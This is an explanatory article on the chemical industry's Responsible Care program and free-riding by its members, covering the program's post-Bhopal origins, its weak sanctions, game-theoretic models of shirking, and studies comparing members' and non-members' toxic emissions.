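# Voluntary industry safety programs and free-riding by their members

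## How Responsible Care began and what it asked of its members

A voluntary program is a code of conduct that firms choose to join and that goes beyond what the law requires. Governments and independent bodies run some of these programs. Industries run others, usually through a trade association, which represents firms in one line of business and is funded by their dues. Researchers have studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's environmental, health and safety program, more than any other. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, runs it in the United States. The association requires all its members to take part, but chemical companies can choose whether to join the association.

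If a program like this one works, the whole industry gets a better reputation and perhaps lighter regulation, but only the firms that do the work bear the cost. Free-riding means sharing in a collective benefit without helping to pay for it. A company can free-ride by never joining, or by joining and using the program's name without doing what the program requires, which is called shirking.

### One reputation for a whole industry

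In 1984, about 20 tons of methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The leak killed at least 3,000 people and injured about 200,000, according to *Policing Pollution*, Gunningham's 1994 study of Responsible Care for Australia's Criminology Research Council. Bhopal was the worst of a series of chemical accidents. Gunningham cites a count of 17 potentially catastrophic accidents in the United States between 1964 and 1989 in which the estimated volume and toxicity of the chemicals released exceeded Bhopal's.

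Public opinion of the industry was falling over the same years. The association's polling, reported in Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the unfavorable share rose from 40% to 58%. Figures for only two years can't show how much of this change was due to Bhopal, and 1990 was after the program's launch. In another 1990 poll that Gunningham reports, only the tobacco industry had a worse rating for public acceptability.

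Large companies found that their own conduct hardly affected what most people thought of them. In the early 1980s, Dow's Canadian subsidiary measured opinion at different distances from its plants. *Responsible Care*, a case study of the Canadian program by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), reports that people within six kilometres of a plant viewed Dow differently from chemical companies in general, while people farther away judged Dow by the industry's image. American polls similarly found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical firm from another.

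King and Lenox call this shared good name a reputational commons, comparing it to a fishery, which every boat depends on and any boat can damage. They also point out that overfishing hurts fishermen directly, by leaving fewer fish to catch, while pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through what people think of it. A trade association, unlike a fishing cooperative, can therefore protect its members by changing perceptions without reducing the pollution.

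### From Canada to the United States

The program began in Canada. In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions, which members were free to sign or not. Some refused because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might use the statement as the standard of proper care. The association made the statement a condition of membership in 1984 and later wrote detailed codes to support it. Moffet and colleagues consider two events of that year decisive, a poll showing wide public distrust and the Bhopal disaster. In 1988, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*, the Canadians presented the idea to their American counterparts.

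In the United States, the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association considered Responsible Care at a two-day meeting in Laguna Niguel, California, in September 1988. The minutes (Chemical Manufacturers Association, 1988) show that the proposal came from the board's Public Perception Committee, led by Paul Oreffice of Dow. Over the summer, the committee had presented it to 118 executives from 88 member companies at three regional meetings. The board approved it unanimously and gave it three staff and $250,000 for the rest of the fiscal year. This was a small budget for an association that had taken in $15.7 million in the previous two months, though member companies would bear most of the cost of compliance.

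Critics have emphasized the program's origins in public relations. LaPlante (1998), in *Trust Us, Don't Track Us*, a report for the campaign group U.S. PIRG, described it as a campaign to reverse the industry's bad image. The committee's name lends some support to this, and the association never hid that it wanted to improve public perception. Gunningham thought public relations was not the only motive. Explosions and large leaks are hard to hide, and he found some evidence that executives at the major companies had concluded during the 1980s that advertising would not be enough and that performance had to change too. A company can want both a better image for the industry and better performance of its own, but a small company that the public doesn't know has little reason to want the second, since it gains little from its own improvement and still benefits from everyone else's.

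Sources disagree on whether the American program dates from 1988 or 1989. King and Lenox write that members ratified it in October 1989, and Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, also gives 1989. The American Chemistry Council gives 1988, and records from the time support that date. They include the board minutes and the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1990-1991 Directory* (1990) and *1991-1992 Directory* (1991). Both directories state that members voted on October 30, 1988 to make participation an obligation of membership. King and Lenox probably mean the same vote but date it a year late. The later date still has some merit, because the board did not adopt the first detailed code until November 6, 1989, and members had only general principles to follow before then. King and Lenox treat 1990 as the first year of participation, which is reasonable with either start date.

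### Ten principles and six codes

To join, a company signed a one-page statement of ten guiding principles. It promised, among other things, to respond to community concerns, to report hazards promptly to officials and the public, to advise customers on safe use and disposal, and to help fix problems left by past disposal of hazardous substances. It also had to tell its employees about the commitment and instruct its managers to make "good faith efforts" to carry out the codes.

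The six codes held the detail, more than 100 management practices in all. The association brought them in over several years.

| Code | Board adoption | One thing a member had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Community Awareness and Emergency Response | November 1989 | Rehearse the plant's emergency plan at least once a year |
| Pollution Prevention | April 1990 (first part) | Keep an inventory of wastes and releases at each plant |
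| Process Safety | September 1990 | Review the safety of new or modified plants before start-up |
| Distribution | November 1990 | Choose carriers with regard to their safety and legal compliance |
| Employee Health and Safety | Planned for January 1992 | Identify and assess workplace hazards |
| Product Stewardship | Planned for April 1992 | Share safety information with customers and suppliers |

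Some of these practices were specific enough for an outsider to check, such as whether a plant had held an emergency exercise in the past year. Many others depended on the company's own judgment of what was adequate, and the company was also the one that reported on them. Once a year each member filled in a form giving the stage it had reached on each practice, and its chief executive signed it. At first there was no deadline, and the association told members they could move at their own pace as long as they reported continued progress. According to the original proposal, it made no sense to expect all members to be equally far along at the same time, because they differed in size and circumstances.

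### Practices without emission levels

King and Lenox observe that the codes Responsible Care members promised to follow set standards for inputs and not for outputs. Inputs are things a company does or puts in place, such as a plan, a training course or a specialist on the staff. Outputs are the results, such as the pounds of a toxic chemical that leave the plant in a year.

The clearest example is the pollution prevention code, whose central practice, in the text of the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Responsible Care* codes, is "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". Companies were to prefer cutting pollution at the source, then recycling, then treatment. The code contains no figure for how large the reduction should be. Suppose two plants each release a million pounds of solvent a year. One redesigns its process and cuts its releases by half, while the other tightens some valves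 and cuts them by 1%. Both managers can report the practice as in place. Even a plant with rising emissions could remain in good standing for a time, since the code allowed for increases in a given year due to higher production or new operations.

King and Lenox suggest that a company could meet the requirement by using less paper in its offices. The code's glossary defines waste as any leftover gas, liquid or solid at a site, hazardous or not, which seems to include office paper. A company that did nothing else would have had trouble meeting other parts of the code, which required members to assess the harm their releases might do and set priorities accordingly. It would have violated the code's purpose more clearly than any specific provision. The code also called for numerical goals for the most harmful substances, but each company chose its own.

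The lack of a common target was deliberate. Federal law had just begun to require manufacturing plants to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes these reports as the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). The inventory goes back to 1987 and has a separate entry for each plant. A plant must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Companies filed their first reports in July 1988, two months before the Laguna Niguel meeting, and the board expected public concern to grow once the agency released the data early the next year.

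So the directors discussed whether the association should have a program for cutting these releases. The minutes of the Chemical Manufacturers Association's executive committee (1988) list several ideas from the first day, including a goal of overall reduction without a yearly percentage for each company. The next day the board chairman, Robert Forney, summed up in favor of avoiding industry-wide numerical goals and emphasizing local or company ones. He added that the matter might be best handled as a code within Responsible Care, which is roughly what happened. Under the finished code, members did send the association their TRI figures for every plant, for the stated purpose of compiling industry trends.

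### "Velvet glove, but no iron fist"

The rules allowed the association to expel a company in an "extreme case", where it had consistently failed to follow the principles. Representatives of the association would first meet the company's senior executive and try to win the company over. If the company still made no commitment, the board could end its membership after due process. The procedure did not provide for fining noncompliant companies, publishing their names or reporting them to a regulator. Antitrust law partly explains these omissions because, as King and Lenox note, it often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another through a collective agreement.

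When King and Lenox studied the program, the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet its requirements. For some years this would have been difficult, because the association did not know which members were failing. Members sent their self-assessments to the association "or its designated agent", and Nash reports that in the early years only a consultant, hired to add up the results for all members, knew how any individual company was doing. In 1996 the board decided to disclose the names of lagging firms to one of its own committees, and staff and board members then contacted those firms and urged them to do more. Outside reviews of members' management systems were available from 1994, but they were optional.

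A member of the association's board described this approach in 1998 as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies that lagged behind their peers faced telephone calls, offers of help and embarrassment at regional meetings of executives, but no penalty if they still changed nothing. The pressure may have had some effect, since Nash mentions reports that a few firms resigned rather than improve. The Canadian association was a little firmer. It asked one member to leave for not carrying out the requirements on public outreach, according to Moffet and colleagues.

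Economists would expect two kinds of trouble from a program with these rules. The first is adverse selection. If a program admits companies whatever their record, those with the worst records gain the most from looking respectable, so they will tend to fill up the membership. The second is moral hazard, where companies try less hard once they have joined, either because nobody can see how much effort they make or because membership softens the consequences of doing badly. Either problem could leave members dirtier than non-members, but only under moral hazard does joining itself make a company perform worse.

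Separating the two requires data on how both members and non-members performed before and after the members took on the obligation. The TRI comes close to providing this, since its data begin in 1987, the year before the American association adopted Responsible Care. It also covers far more companies than the association did. Of the roughly 1,500 chemical firms in King and Lenox's sample, only 130 were taking part in 1990, though these were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

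## Why a member might join and then not comply

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a company can sign a code like Responsible Care, hope that the whole industry follows it, and still be better off ignoring it.

In a simple example, ten identical firms share one reputation. Following the code costs a firm 3 units a year, where a unit could be a million dollars. Each firm that complies improves the reputation by an amount worth 1 unit to every firm, itself included. If all ten comply, each gets 10 and pays 3, for a net gain of 7. If none complies, each gains nothing.

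Suppose that when any of ten firms complies, it spends 3 and every firm, including itself, gains 1. Each firm's compliance is then worth 10 to the industry. If all ten comply, each ends up with 7. If one shirks, it gets 9 and the other nine get 6 each. A firm does better by shirking however many of the others comply. If k of the other nine comply, it gets k by shirking and k + 1 − 3, or k − 2, by complying, so shirking is always better by 2. If all ten firms reason this way, they end up with 0 each instead of 7.

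### How membership can weaken outside pressure

Most firms also face some pressure individually. Customers can buy elsewhere, neighbors can oppose a permit, and regulators can inspect more often. Suppose this pressure costs a firm 3 if it does not comply and nothing if it does. Complying now brings a firm 1 + 3 = 4, which is more than it costs, so all ten firms comply without any program.

Now the trade association sets up a program that admits any firm and checks nothing. Outsiders can't see what happens inside a plant, so they take membership as a sign of good conduct, and the pressure on a member that shirks falls to 1. Complying then brings a member only 1 + 1 = 2, which is less than the cost. A firm that would have complied outside the program therefore stops complying once it joins, which is an example of moral hazard.

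King and Lenox give two reasons why the pressure might fall. Without a common code, companies would respond to public concern in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. A common code removes many of these differences and so acts as a "smoke screen". Membership can also serve as a kind of insurance. After an accident or in a lawsuit, a company can point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. Both effects depend on outsiders being unable to judge a member's performance for themselves. Whether outsiders actually go easier on members is an empirical question.

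With the same numbers, adverse selection arises if compliance costs differ between firms. The owner of an old, dirty plant might have to pay 5 to comply. Outside the program this firm does not comply, because complying brings only 4, and it suffers the full pressure of 3. Joining without complying cuts that loss to 1, so membership is worth 2 to it. A firm with a compliance cost of 3 gains only 1 by joining without complying, because outside the program it would have complied at a net cost of 2. A firm that is already clean gains nothing. The dirtiest firm therefore has the strongest reason to join, although joining does not change its behavior. The program makes only the middle firm dirtier.

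### What a penalty has to do

Suppose the association catches a shirking member with probability p and fines it F. On average, shirking then costs pF more than before. A member complies if 1 + 1 + pF > 3, so pF must be greater than 1. No fine is large enough if the association never catches anyone, and if it catches one shirker in ten, the fine has to exceed 10, more than three times the cost of complying.

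| Situation | What a firm gets from its own compliance | Cost | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation only | 1 | 3 | No |
| Full outside pressure | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Membership weakens the pressure | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | No |
| Membership with a penalty | 2 + pF | 3 | Only if pF > 1 |

In the early years of Responsible Care, both p and F were close to zero because the association did not know which members were failing and had no fines to impose. Most voluntary agreements had no explicit way to punish firms that cooperated only symbolically, and some could not even identify them, according to earlier research quoted in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011). Symbolic adoption means adopting the outward form of a code without changing behavior, and it can come from naivety as well as deceit.

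Expulsion, the one formal penalty Responsible Care had, is weaker than it looks. A shirking member in the example loses 1 to outside pressure. If the association expels it, it faces the full pressure of 3 again, and its best choice is to comply on its own at a net loss of 2, so expulsion makes it worse off by only 1. Even if the association were certain to catch it, the firm would have no clear reason to comply as a member. The threat works only if the firm would also lose something else it values, such as lobbying or technical advice. If those services are worth 4, the firm loses 5 by being expelled, and a one-in-five chance of being caught is just enough to make it indifferent between shirking and complying. The loss from leaving also limits how harsh any other penalty can be, because a member that finds a fine too high can resign.

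### Why a large firm may comply alone

The general argument comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested individuals will not act in their group's shared interest unless the group is quite small or something forces or specially rewards them. He was disputing the common assumption that groups naturally act in their shared interest. According to Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

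The name is a little unfair to Olson, who described several ways in which groups do act. One depends on the group being small. In Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), each member of a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit of anything it does for the group, and each member of a group of a million gets a millionth. If only two firms shared the total benefit of 10 in the example, each would get 5 from its own compliance and would willingly pay the 3. Two firms can also bargain, since each notices what the other does. In a very large group, nobody notices if one member fails to contribute, so the members have nothing to bargain over.

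Another way depends on differences in size. Suppose one of the ten firms has a famous name and so much business in the industry that each complying firm's effect on the common reputation is worth 4 to it. This firm gains 4 − 3 = 1 by complying, even if nobody else does. The nine small firms each receive 1 without doing anything and still have no reason to comply. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". Military alliances show the same pattern. *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* says the American contribution to NATO is large because a member twice as big, other things equal, benefits twice as much from each unit of defense.

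King and Lenox argue that Du Pont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that joining Responsible Care made sense whatever other companies did. Size alone does not determine whether joining makes sense, because a large company also has more plants to clean up. A well-known brand such as Clorox raises the value of a good reputation without raising the cost of compliance. Diversification lowers that value. The public did not think of General Electric as a chemical company, even though it had a large chemical business.

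Gunningham adds that large companies usually have newer technology and can afford to wait longer for a return, while small ones often run old plants and can't easily borrow against future earnings to pay for improvements. In Australia, the association that represented many of the smaller chemical companies withdrew from Responsible Care. It cited the cost and the risk that the code on community information would force its members to reveal commercial secrets.

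Delmas and Keller (2005), following Olson, point out that a firm that benefits enough from a public good will help provide it regardless of how others respond. A few leading firms may therefore start a program and carry it out in good faith while many others do little, so the founders' good conduct is weak evidence about the rest of the membership.

### When a regulator threatens everyone

The example has so far left out the government, although avoiding regulation is often a reason for having a program. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry whose regulator sets a limit on total emissions. The regulator imposes a tax only if the firms fail to meet the limit voluntarily. It then taxes the emissions of every firm, at a rate high enough to bring the total down to the limit.

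The simplest case has two firms, each of which would normally emit 10 units and earn $100. Cutting emissions costs a firm, in dollars, the square of the number of units it cuts. The regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 units to 16. Under a tax, each firm would cut 2 units and end up with $64 after paying the tax. If both firms take part in the voluntary agreement, each cuts 2 units and keeps $96. If only one takes part, it has to cut all 4 units and keeps $84, while the other keeps $100.

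If both firms take part, either one can raise its profit from $96 to $100 by dropping out. If neither takes part, either one can raise its profit from $64 to $84 by stepping in. The only stable outcome is therefore for one firm to do all the work while the other free-rides. The firm doing the work would rather change places, but quitting would bring on the tax and leave it worse off.

The same logic applies with more firms. Dawson and Segerson show that the only stable group that meets the limit is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. A larger group is unstable because any member could leave and the rest would still find it worthwhile to meet the limit. If a member leaves the smallest group, the agreement becomes unprofitable for those who stay, and it collapses.

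The ten firms can illustrate this if we leave out the outside pressure and the penalty, and assume the regulator will impose a cost of 5 on every firm unless at least six comply. A firm that expects exactly five others to comply gains 6 − 3 = 3 by complying. If it shirks, it gains 5 from the others' work but loses 5 to the regulator, which leaves 0. All six firms comply because each is pivotal, meaning that the regulator would impose the cost if any one of them stopped. The remaining four firms gain 6 each by free-riding. If one of them complied too, it would gain only 7 − 3 = 4.

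The industry gains 42 in total from this outcome, which is less than the 70 it would gain under full compliance but much better than nothing. However, if no firm expects the others to act, none will, because one firm alone can't prevent the penalty, and all ten then lose 5 each. Dawson and Segerson find a similar second outcome whenever a single firm would not gain from meeting the whole limit alone, though they think firms might settle on the better one. A firm also has to believe the threat. If the regulator acts with probability q, a pivotal firm complies only if 1 + 5q > 3, so q has to be above 40%. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, a related model of agreements made under a legislative threat, likewise finds that the amount of pollution a single firm cuts depends on how likely the legislation is.

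Free-riding in this model makes the reduction more expensive than it would be under the tax, though total pollution meets the limit either way. In the two-firm case, one firm cutting 4 units costs $16, while two firms cutting 2 units each would cost $8 altogether.

The model assumes that participating firms do their share and that the regulator can measure the result, which is more optimistic than a program like Responsible Care would justify on its own. If the regulator counted signatures instead, all ten firms could sign without complying, and the threat would disappear. A threat against the whole industry makes some firms comply only if it depends on what firms do. The promise of a code may also be enough to reduce the demand for a law, which would serve the industry's purpose before any member changed its behavior.

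### Programs as clubs

Olson's other solution was the "selective incentive", a reward or punishment that depends on whether a member has contributed. Labor unions have used the closed shop, which makes membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. A voluntary program's selective incentive is usually the right to use its name or logo.

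Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, build a theory of voluntary programs on this idea. Some companies would pay to pollute less if customers, investors or regulators rewarded them for it, and some of those outsiders would like to reward clean companies but can't tell which ones they are. A program with a credible name solves this information problem for both sides. Economists call the reputation that members get from the name a club good. Many users can share a club good, but its owner can exclude people who don't pay, as with a golf course or a toll road. Cleaner air is not a club good, because nobody can keep a neighbor from breathing it.

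Members of a voluntary program typically spend much more on doing the required work than on fees. For example, ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its environmental affairs, requires members to set up a management system and have an outsider audit it. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) cites an estimate of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant for this. Shirking is easier when the main obligation is work, because a program knows whether a member has paid its fee but may not know whether it has reduced its waste.

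The theory therefore treats free-riding by outsiders and shirking by members as separate problems. Keeping the logo from outsiders gives them a reason to join, but it doesn't stop members from shirking. In the ten-firm example, suppose the logo is worth 4 to any member. All ten firms will want it, but a member has it whether or not it complies. Leaving the logo aside, the member still gets 2 from complying and 3 from shirking, so it shirks. If only members that comply can keep the logo, complying brings 2 + 4 = 6 and shirking still brings 3, so all members comply.

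Potoski and Prakash use the term "swords" for the tools that deal with shirkers: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. In the example, audits and disclosure raise p, the chance of getting caught, and sanctions raise F. These measures cost money, and strict rules can deter firms from joining. A program with demanding standards may attract a few companies that were already clean, while a lax one may attract hundreds without changing what they do. In *Green Clubs*, van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010) find a related tension in a formal model, between free-riding and the crowding familiar from other clubs. Customers can't use a logo to tell companies apart if every company carries it.

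Responsible Care fits the club model only partly. Its logo was reserved for members, but non-members also benefited from any improvement in the industry's reputation. Potoski and Prakash see this as a reason why some industry associations want every firm to join and make their programs compulsory for members. Compulsion reduces free-riding by non-members, but it also brings into the program firms that wanted the association's lobbying and had no interest in the code, and those firms are likely to shirk.

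### How a program could work without penalties

All of this assumes that a company decides only by comparing 2 with 3. Sociologists and some scholars of regulation think this leaves out much of what a trade association does. Rees (1997), in *Development of Communitarian Regulation in the Chemical Industry*, studied Responsible Care as "communitarian regulation", in which an industry governs itself as a community. Companies in one industry know each other, copy each other and care about each other's opinions. King and Lenox, who tested the idea, describe three ways such a community could change behavior without formal penalties.

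One pressure to comply is shame, such as the embarrassment that executives of lagging companies faced at the association's meetings. King and Lenox report that the association considered this its most effective form of pressure. It held thousands of meetings a year, which also helped the leading firms identify the lagging ones. Shame might work better than a small fine because the person who decides whether to comply feels the shame, while the shareholders pay the fine. In the example, a member would comply if it were willing to give up more than 1 to avoid the embarrassment of shirking.

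But shame, like a fine, works only if someone notices the violation. It also depends on whose opinion the member cares about. Gunningham expected it to have little effect on many of the worst offenders, which were small firms with little public image to protect. He put more hope in pressure from trading partners. Dow audited new customers before agreeing to supply them with hazardous chemicals, and a small firm that needed Dow's products had to take the results seriously. A supplier can impose this kind of penalty without the association's approval.

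Norms could have a deeper effect, because they change what managers want. Companies had traditionally taken responsibility for a chemical only inside the plant. Under the codes on distribution and product stewardship, they were expected to feel responsible for it over its whole life. Under the code on community awareness, they were expected to treat a plant's neighbors as having a say in how it operated. A manager who believes these things does not need to be watched. The belief might even grow out of a formality, if a company set up a neighbors' panel because the code required it and its managers then got used to answering the panel's questions.

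The third way is learning. The codes were partly a manual, with about 15 practices in each, and the association ran workshops on how to carry them out. Some improvements, such as recycling or using less energy, save money, and a firm may have missed them because it did not know about them. If shared know-how reduced the cost of compliance in the example from 3 to 1.5, a member would comply because the benefit of 2 it already receives would exceed the cost. Leading firms have a reason to teach the others. King and Lenox suggest that a company like Du Pont might give away its technology when a better reputation for the industry is worth more to it than keeping the technology secret.

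Potoski and Prakash note that some firms may fail to comply because they lack the staff or the information, especially small firms that joined because a customer asked them to. Fining such a firm would not teach it anything, but offering help to a firm that is shirking deliberately would be useless, so an association has to know why a member is not complying.

Gunningham, drawing on earlier work by Ian Maitland, suggests a less cynical reading of the original dilemma, as a possible "assurance problem". Many companies may be willing to pay their share as long as the others do, and may hold back only because they fear being the one firm that pays. Such a company would prefer the payoff of 7 from full compliance to the 9 from shirking alone. It would comply without the threat of a penalty if it had good evidence that its competitors were complying too. Gunningham did not think moral pressure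 could provide this assurance. He expected that unless the minority of real free riders could be forced to comply, they would drop out of the effort and the willing majority would lose confidence.

### Predictions that separate the two views

Both views can explain why companies with poor records would join, because those companies have the most to hide and the most to learn. Finding that members were dirtier than non-members when the program began would therefore not show which view is right. The views differ on what would happen after a company joins.

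| Question | If the incentives to shirk dominate | If peer pressure, norms and learning dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Do members cut emissions faster than similar non-members? | No, and perhaps more slowly | Yes |
| Which members improve most? | Large, visible firms with their own reasons to comply | Poor performers, who face the most pressure and have the most to learn |
| What happens if a program adds outside audits and real penalties? | Members improve clearly | Members improve little beyond what they were already doing |

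King and Lenox stated the first row as a pair of opposing hypotheses and tested it on American chemical companies. The second row is less clear-cut. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 plants by Nash and Howard (1995), in which Responsible Care most influenced firms that already had some environmental program. Learning may therefore help the better firms most, because they know how to use new information.

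Two things complicate the comparison with non-members. Members were supposed to train their suppliers and customers, so a successful program could improve non-members too and make its own effect look smaller. This could close the gap between the groups, but it would not easily explain members doing worse. Different starting points could explain that, because a company that had made all the cheap reductions before it joined would improve slowly afterwards even if it followed every code. Researchers have to allow for this before they can count slow progress as shirking.

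## Did members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members?

The American Chemistry Council, the trade association that runs Responsible Care, reports in *Protecting the Environment* that its members' plants cut their emissions of hazardous air pollutants by 6% between 2017 and 2023. This figure is hard to interpret without a matching one for non-members, because a whole industry can get cleaner for reasons unrelated to its code. The chemical industry as a whole got cleaner in the years after Bhopal. King and Lenox found that its total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half from 1987 to 1996, so a member that cut its emissions by a third in that time would have fallen behind the industry.

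Two pairs of researchers have used the TRI to compare members with non-members. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from about 1,500 firms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 1988 to 2001 and concentrated on the problem that companies chose whether to belong, which King and Lenox could only partly solve.

### How to compare two chemical plants

Adding up the pounds in a plant's TRI reports would be misleading, because the listed chemicals range from phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon, to food coloring. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by how harmful it is. They based the weights on a federal rule on accidental spills, which sets the amount of each chemical that triggers emergency action. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of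 the alcohol. They used only the 246 chemicals that stayed on the list throughout, since otherwise a plant would seem to get dirtier whenever the government added one.

Suppose a plant releases 10 pounds of arsenic and 20,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol in a year. If 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol count as one pound of arsenic, the plant's toxicity-weighted emissions are 10 + 20,000/5,000 = 14. Arsenic makes up 0.05% of the emissions by weight but 71% of the toxicity-weighted total.

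Large plants usually emit more than small ones, and plants that make artificial fibers emit more than plants that make industrial gases, whoever runs them. For each year and each narrow sector of the industry, King and Lenox worked out how much a plant of a given size typically emitted, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that level. Suppose the plant in the example emits 14, similar plants typically emit 10, and a normal deviation is 4. The plant scores (14 − 10)/4 = +1. A positive score means it is dirtier than its peers. The next year it cuts its emissions by 14%, to 12, but its peers get down to 7. Its score worsens by 0.25, to (12 − 7)/4 = +1.25, even though it pollutes less than before. A company's score is the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

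The scores depend on the toxicity weights used, and experts' weights differ a good deal. A set that the Environmental Protection Agency was developing at the time correlated at only 0.43 with the set King and Lenox used. They also tried a set from Purdue University, which agreed with theirs even less, and report that using it did not change their findings.

### Dirtier firms were likelier to be members

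In 1990 the members of Responsible Care were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other chemical firms. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students in New York whether they recognized the company or its brands. Members also worked in dirtier sectors and emitted more than other firms of the same size in the same sector.

The published correlations imply that, between 1990 and 1996, members' sectors were almost one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between firms) dirtier than those of non-members. Members' scores against their own peers were only about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than non-members' scores. Many members were therefore cleaner than many non-members.

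Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but most members did not join the association because of the program. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, 89% of the records for members' plants come from firms that already belonged in 1988 and 1989, before the association had a detailed code on pollution. These firms had joined for other reasons and chose only whether to stay. If dirty firms had later joined to protect their reputations, the newcomers should have been dirtier than the existing members, but King and Lenox found little difference between the firms that joined after 1990, those that left and those that stayed.

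### Slower improvement, "weakly supported"

King and Lenox looked at how firms' scores changed each year from 1990 to 1996, allowing for each firm's size, sector, visibility, concentration on chemicals and starting score. In their main model, members' scores improved by 0.045 less per year than those of comparable non-members. If the model is right, a member would be about 0.2 points dirtier by 1996 than a non-member that was otherwise identical in 1990. That difference is a quarter of the typical spread between firms.

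The main model adjusts only for differences that King and Lenox measured. Members might also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as having older equipment or making products that were harder to make cleanly. A second kind of model, called a fixed-effects model, gives every firm its own baseline, which removes any permanent differences between firms from the comparison. The drawback is that only firms that joined or left during the period provide information about membership. There were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

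| Comparison, 1990–1996 | Members' yearly improvement relative to non-members' | 95% range, from the published standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, main model | −0.045 | −0.072 to −0.018 |
| Firms, each with its own baseline | −0.070 | −0.148 to +0.008 |
| Plants, main model | −0.021 | −0.037 to −0.005 |
| Plants, each with its own baseline | −0.009 | −0.050 to +0.032 |

With separate baselines, the firm-level estimate is larger but much less precise, and its range just includes zero, so King and Lenox listed the hypothesis that members improve less than non-members as "weakly supported". They were more confident that membership had not made firms improve faster. The firm-level ranges support this, since the most favorable value in either is an advantage of 0.008 a year. The plant-level range with separate baselines is consistent with a larger benefit.

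The main result depends on adjusting for how dirty firms were at the start. Before any adjustment, members and non-members improved at about the same pace (membership had almost no correlation with improvement, at −0.004). Dirtier firms generally improved faster, and members were dirtier, so the model predicts that members would improve faster than non-members. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that this predicted difference accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.045 gap.

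Whether it is fair to expect members to improve faster because they started out dirtier depends on why dirty firms improve. Some have made no effort yet and have cheap reductions available. King and Lenox point out that chance also plays a part. A firm with an accidental release looks dirty that year and better the next, without having changed anything. If members' higher emissions were mostly permanent, they would have had less of this kind of improvement, and the main model overstates how much they should have improved.

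A comparison with the years before the program is less open to this objection. Before 1990, the association's members did not yet have the codes to follow, so King and Lenox could check whether their rate of improvement changed once they did. This time they measured improvement as the yearly percentage change in each firm's total toxicity-weighted emissions. Members and non-members improved at similar rates before 1990. Afterwards, non-members' yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. This difference was statistically significant and remained so when the analysis gave each firm its own baseline.

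King and Lenox conclude from the firm-level figures that members were improving no faster than they had before. Their plant-level figures are more favorable to members, whose plants did speed up after 1990, though clearly less than non-members' plants. In the main model for plants, non-members sped up by 13 points and members by 6, and with a separate baseline for each plant the figures are 19 and 11. The comparison has only a few years of data before 1990, and something else may have changed for non-members at about the same time. For example, the government had just begun to publish the TRI, which may have surprised small firms that nobody had paid attention to before. King and Lenox also suggest that the program might have turned outsiders' attention toward non-members.

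All these models leave most of the variation in improvement unexplained, about 93% in the main one. Much of that is to be expected, because a plant's emissions may stay flat for years and then drop when it installs a scrubber or a new process.

Lenox was less guarded in the press than in the article. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), he called the finding "a black eye for the chemical industry" and said that many members were doing next to nothing to improve. The TRI can show how slowly a company's emissions fell, but not how hard the company tried to reduce them. In the reply that the newspaper printed, Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, did not dispute the numbers. He said the association was taking the research seriously and had replaced the old codes that year. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise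 and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited the study with a direct role in improving the program.

### Comparing firms that made different choices

Firms that join a program differ from firms that don't, so a plain comparison mixes the program's effect with the effects of those differences. This problem, called self-selection, could have misled King and Lenox in either direction. If the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to reduce and wanted help or cover, they would have improved slowly anyway, and the program would look worse than it was. If they were firms that already planned to clean up, it would look better than it was.

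Ideally, membership would have been assigned by lottery. Since it wasn't, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for a substitute, a circumstance that made a company more or less likely to belong but did not itself affect the plant's pollution. Economists call this an instrumental variable, or an instrument.

In an invented example, 1,000 plants have owners with other plants under strict air-pollution rules, and 1,000 similar plants do not. The strict rules force the owners to clean up those other plants anyway, so following the program's code takes them less extra work, and more of them join. In the first group, 600 plants have owners in the program, compared with 400 in the second. Plants in the first group emit 102 units on average, and those in the second emit 100. Only the extra membership should account for the 2-unit difference. Membership is 20 percentage points more common in the first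 group, so membership raises a plant's emissions by 2/0.2 = 10 units.

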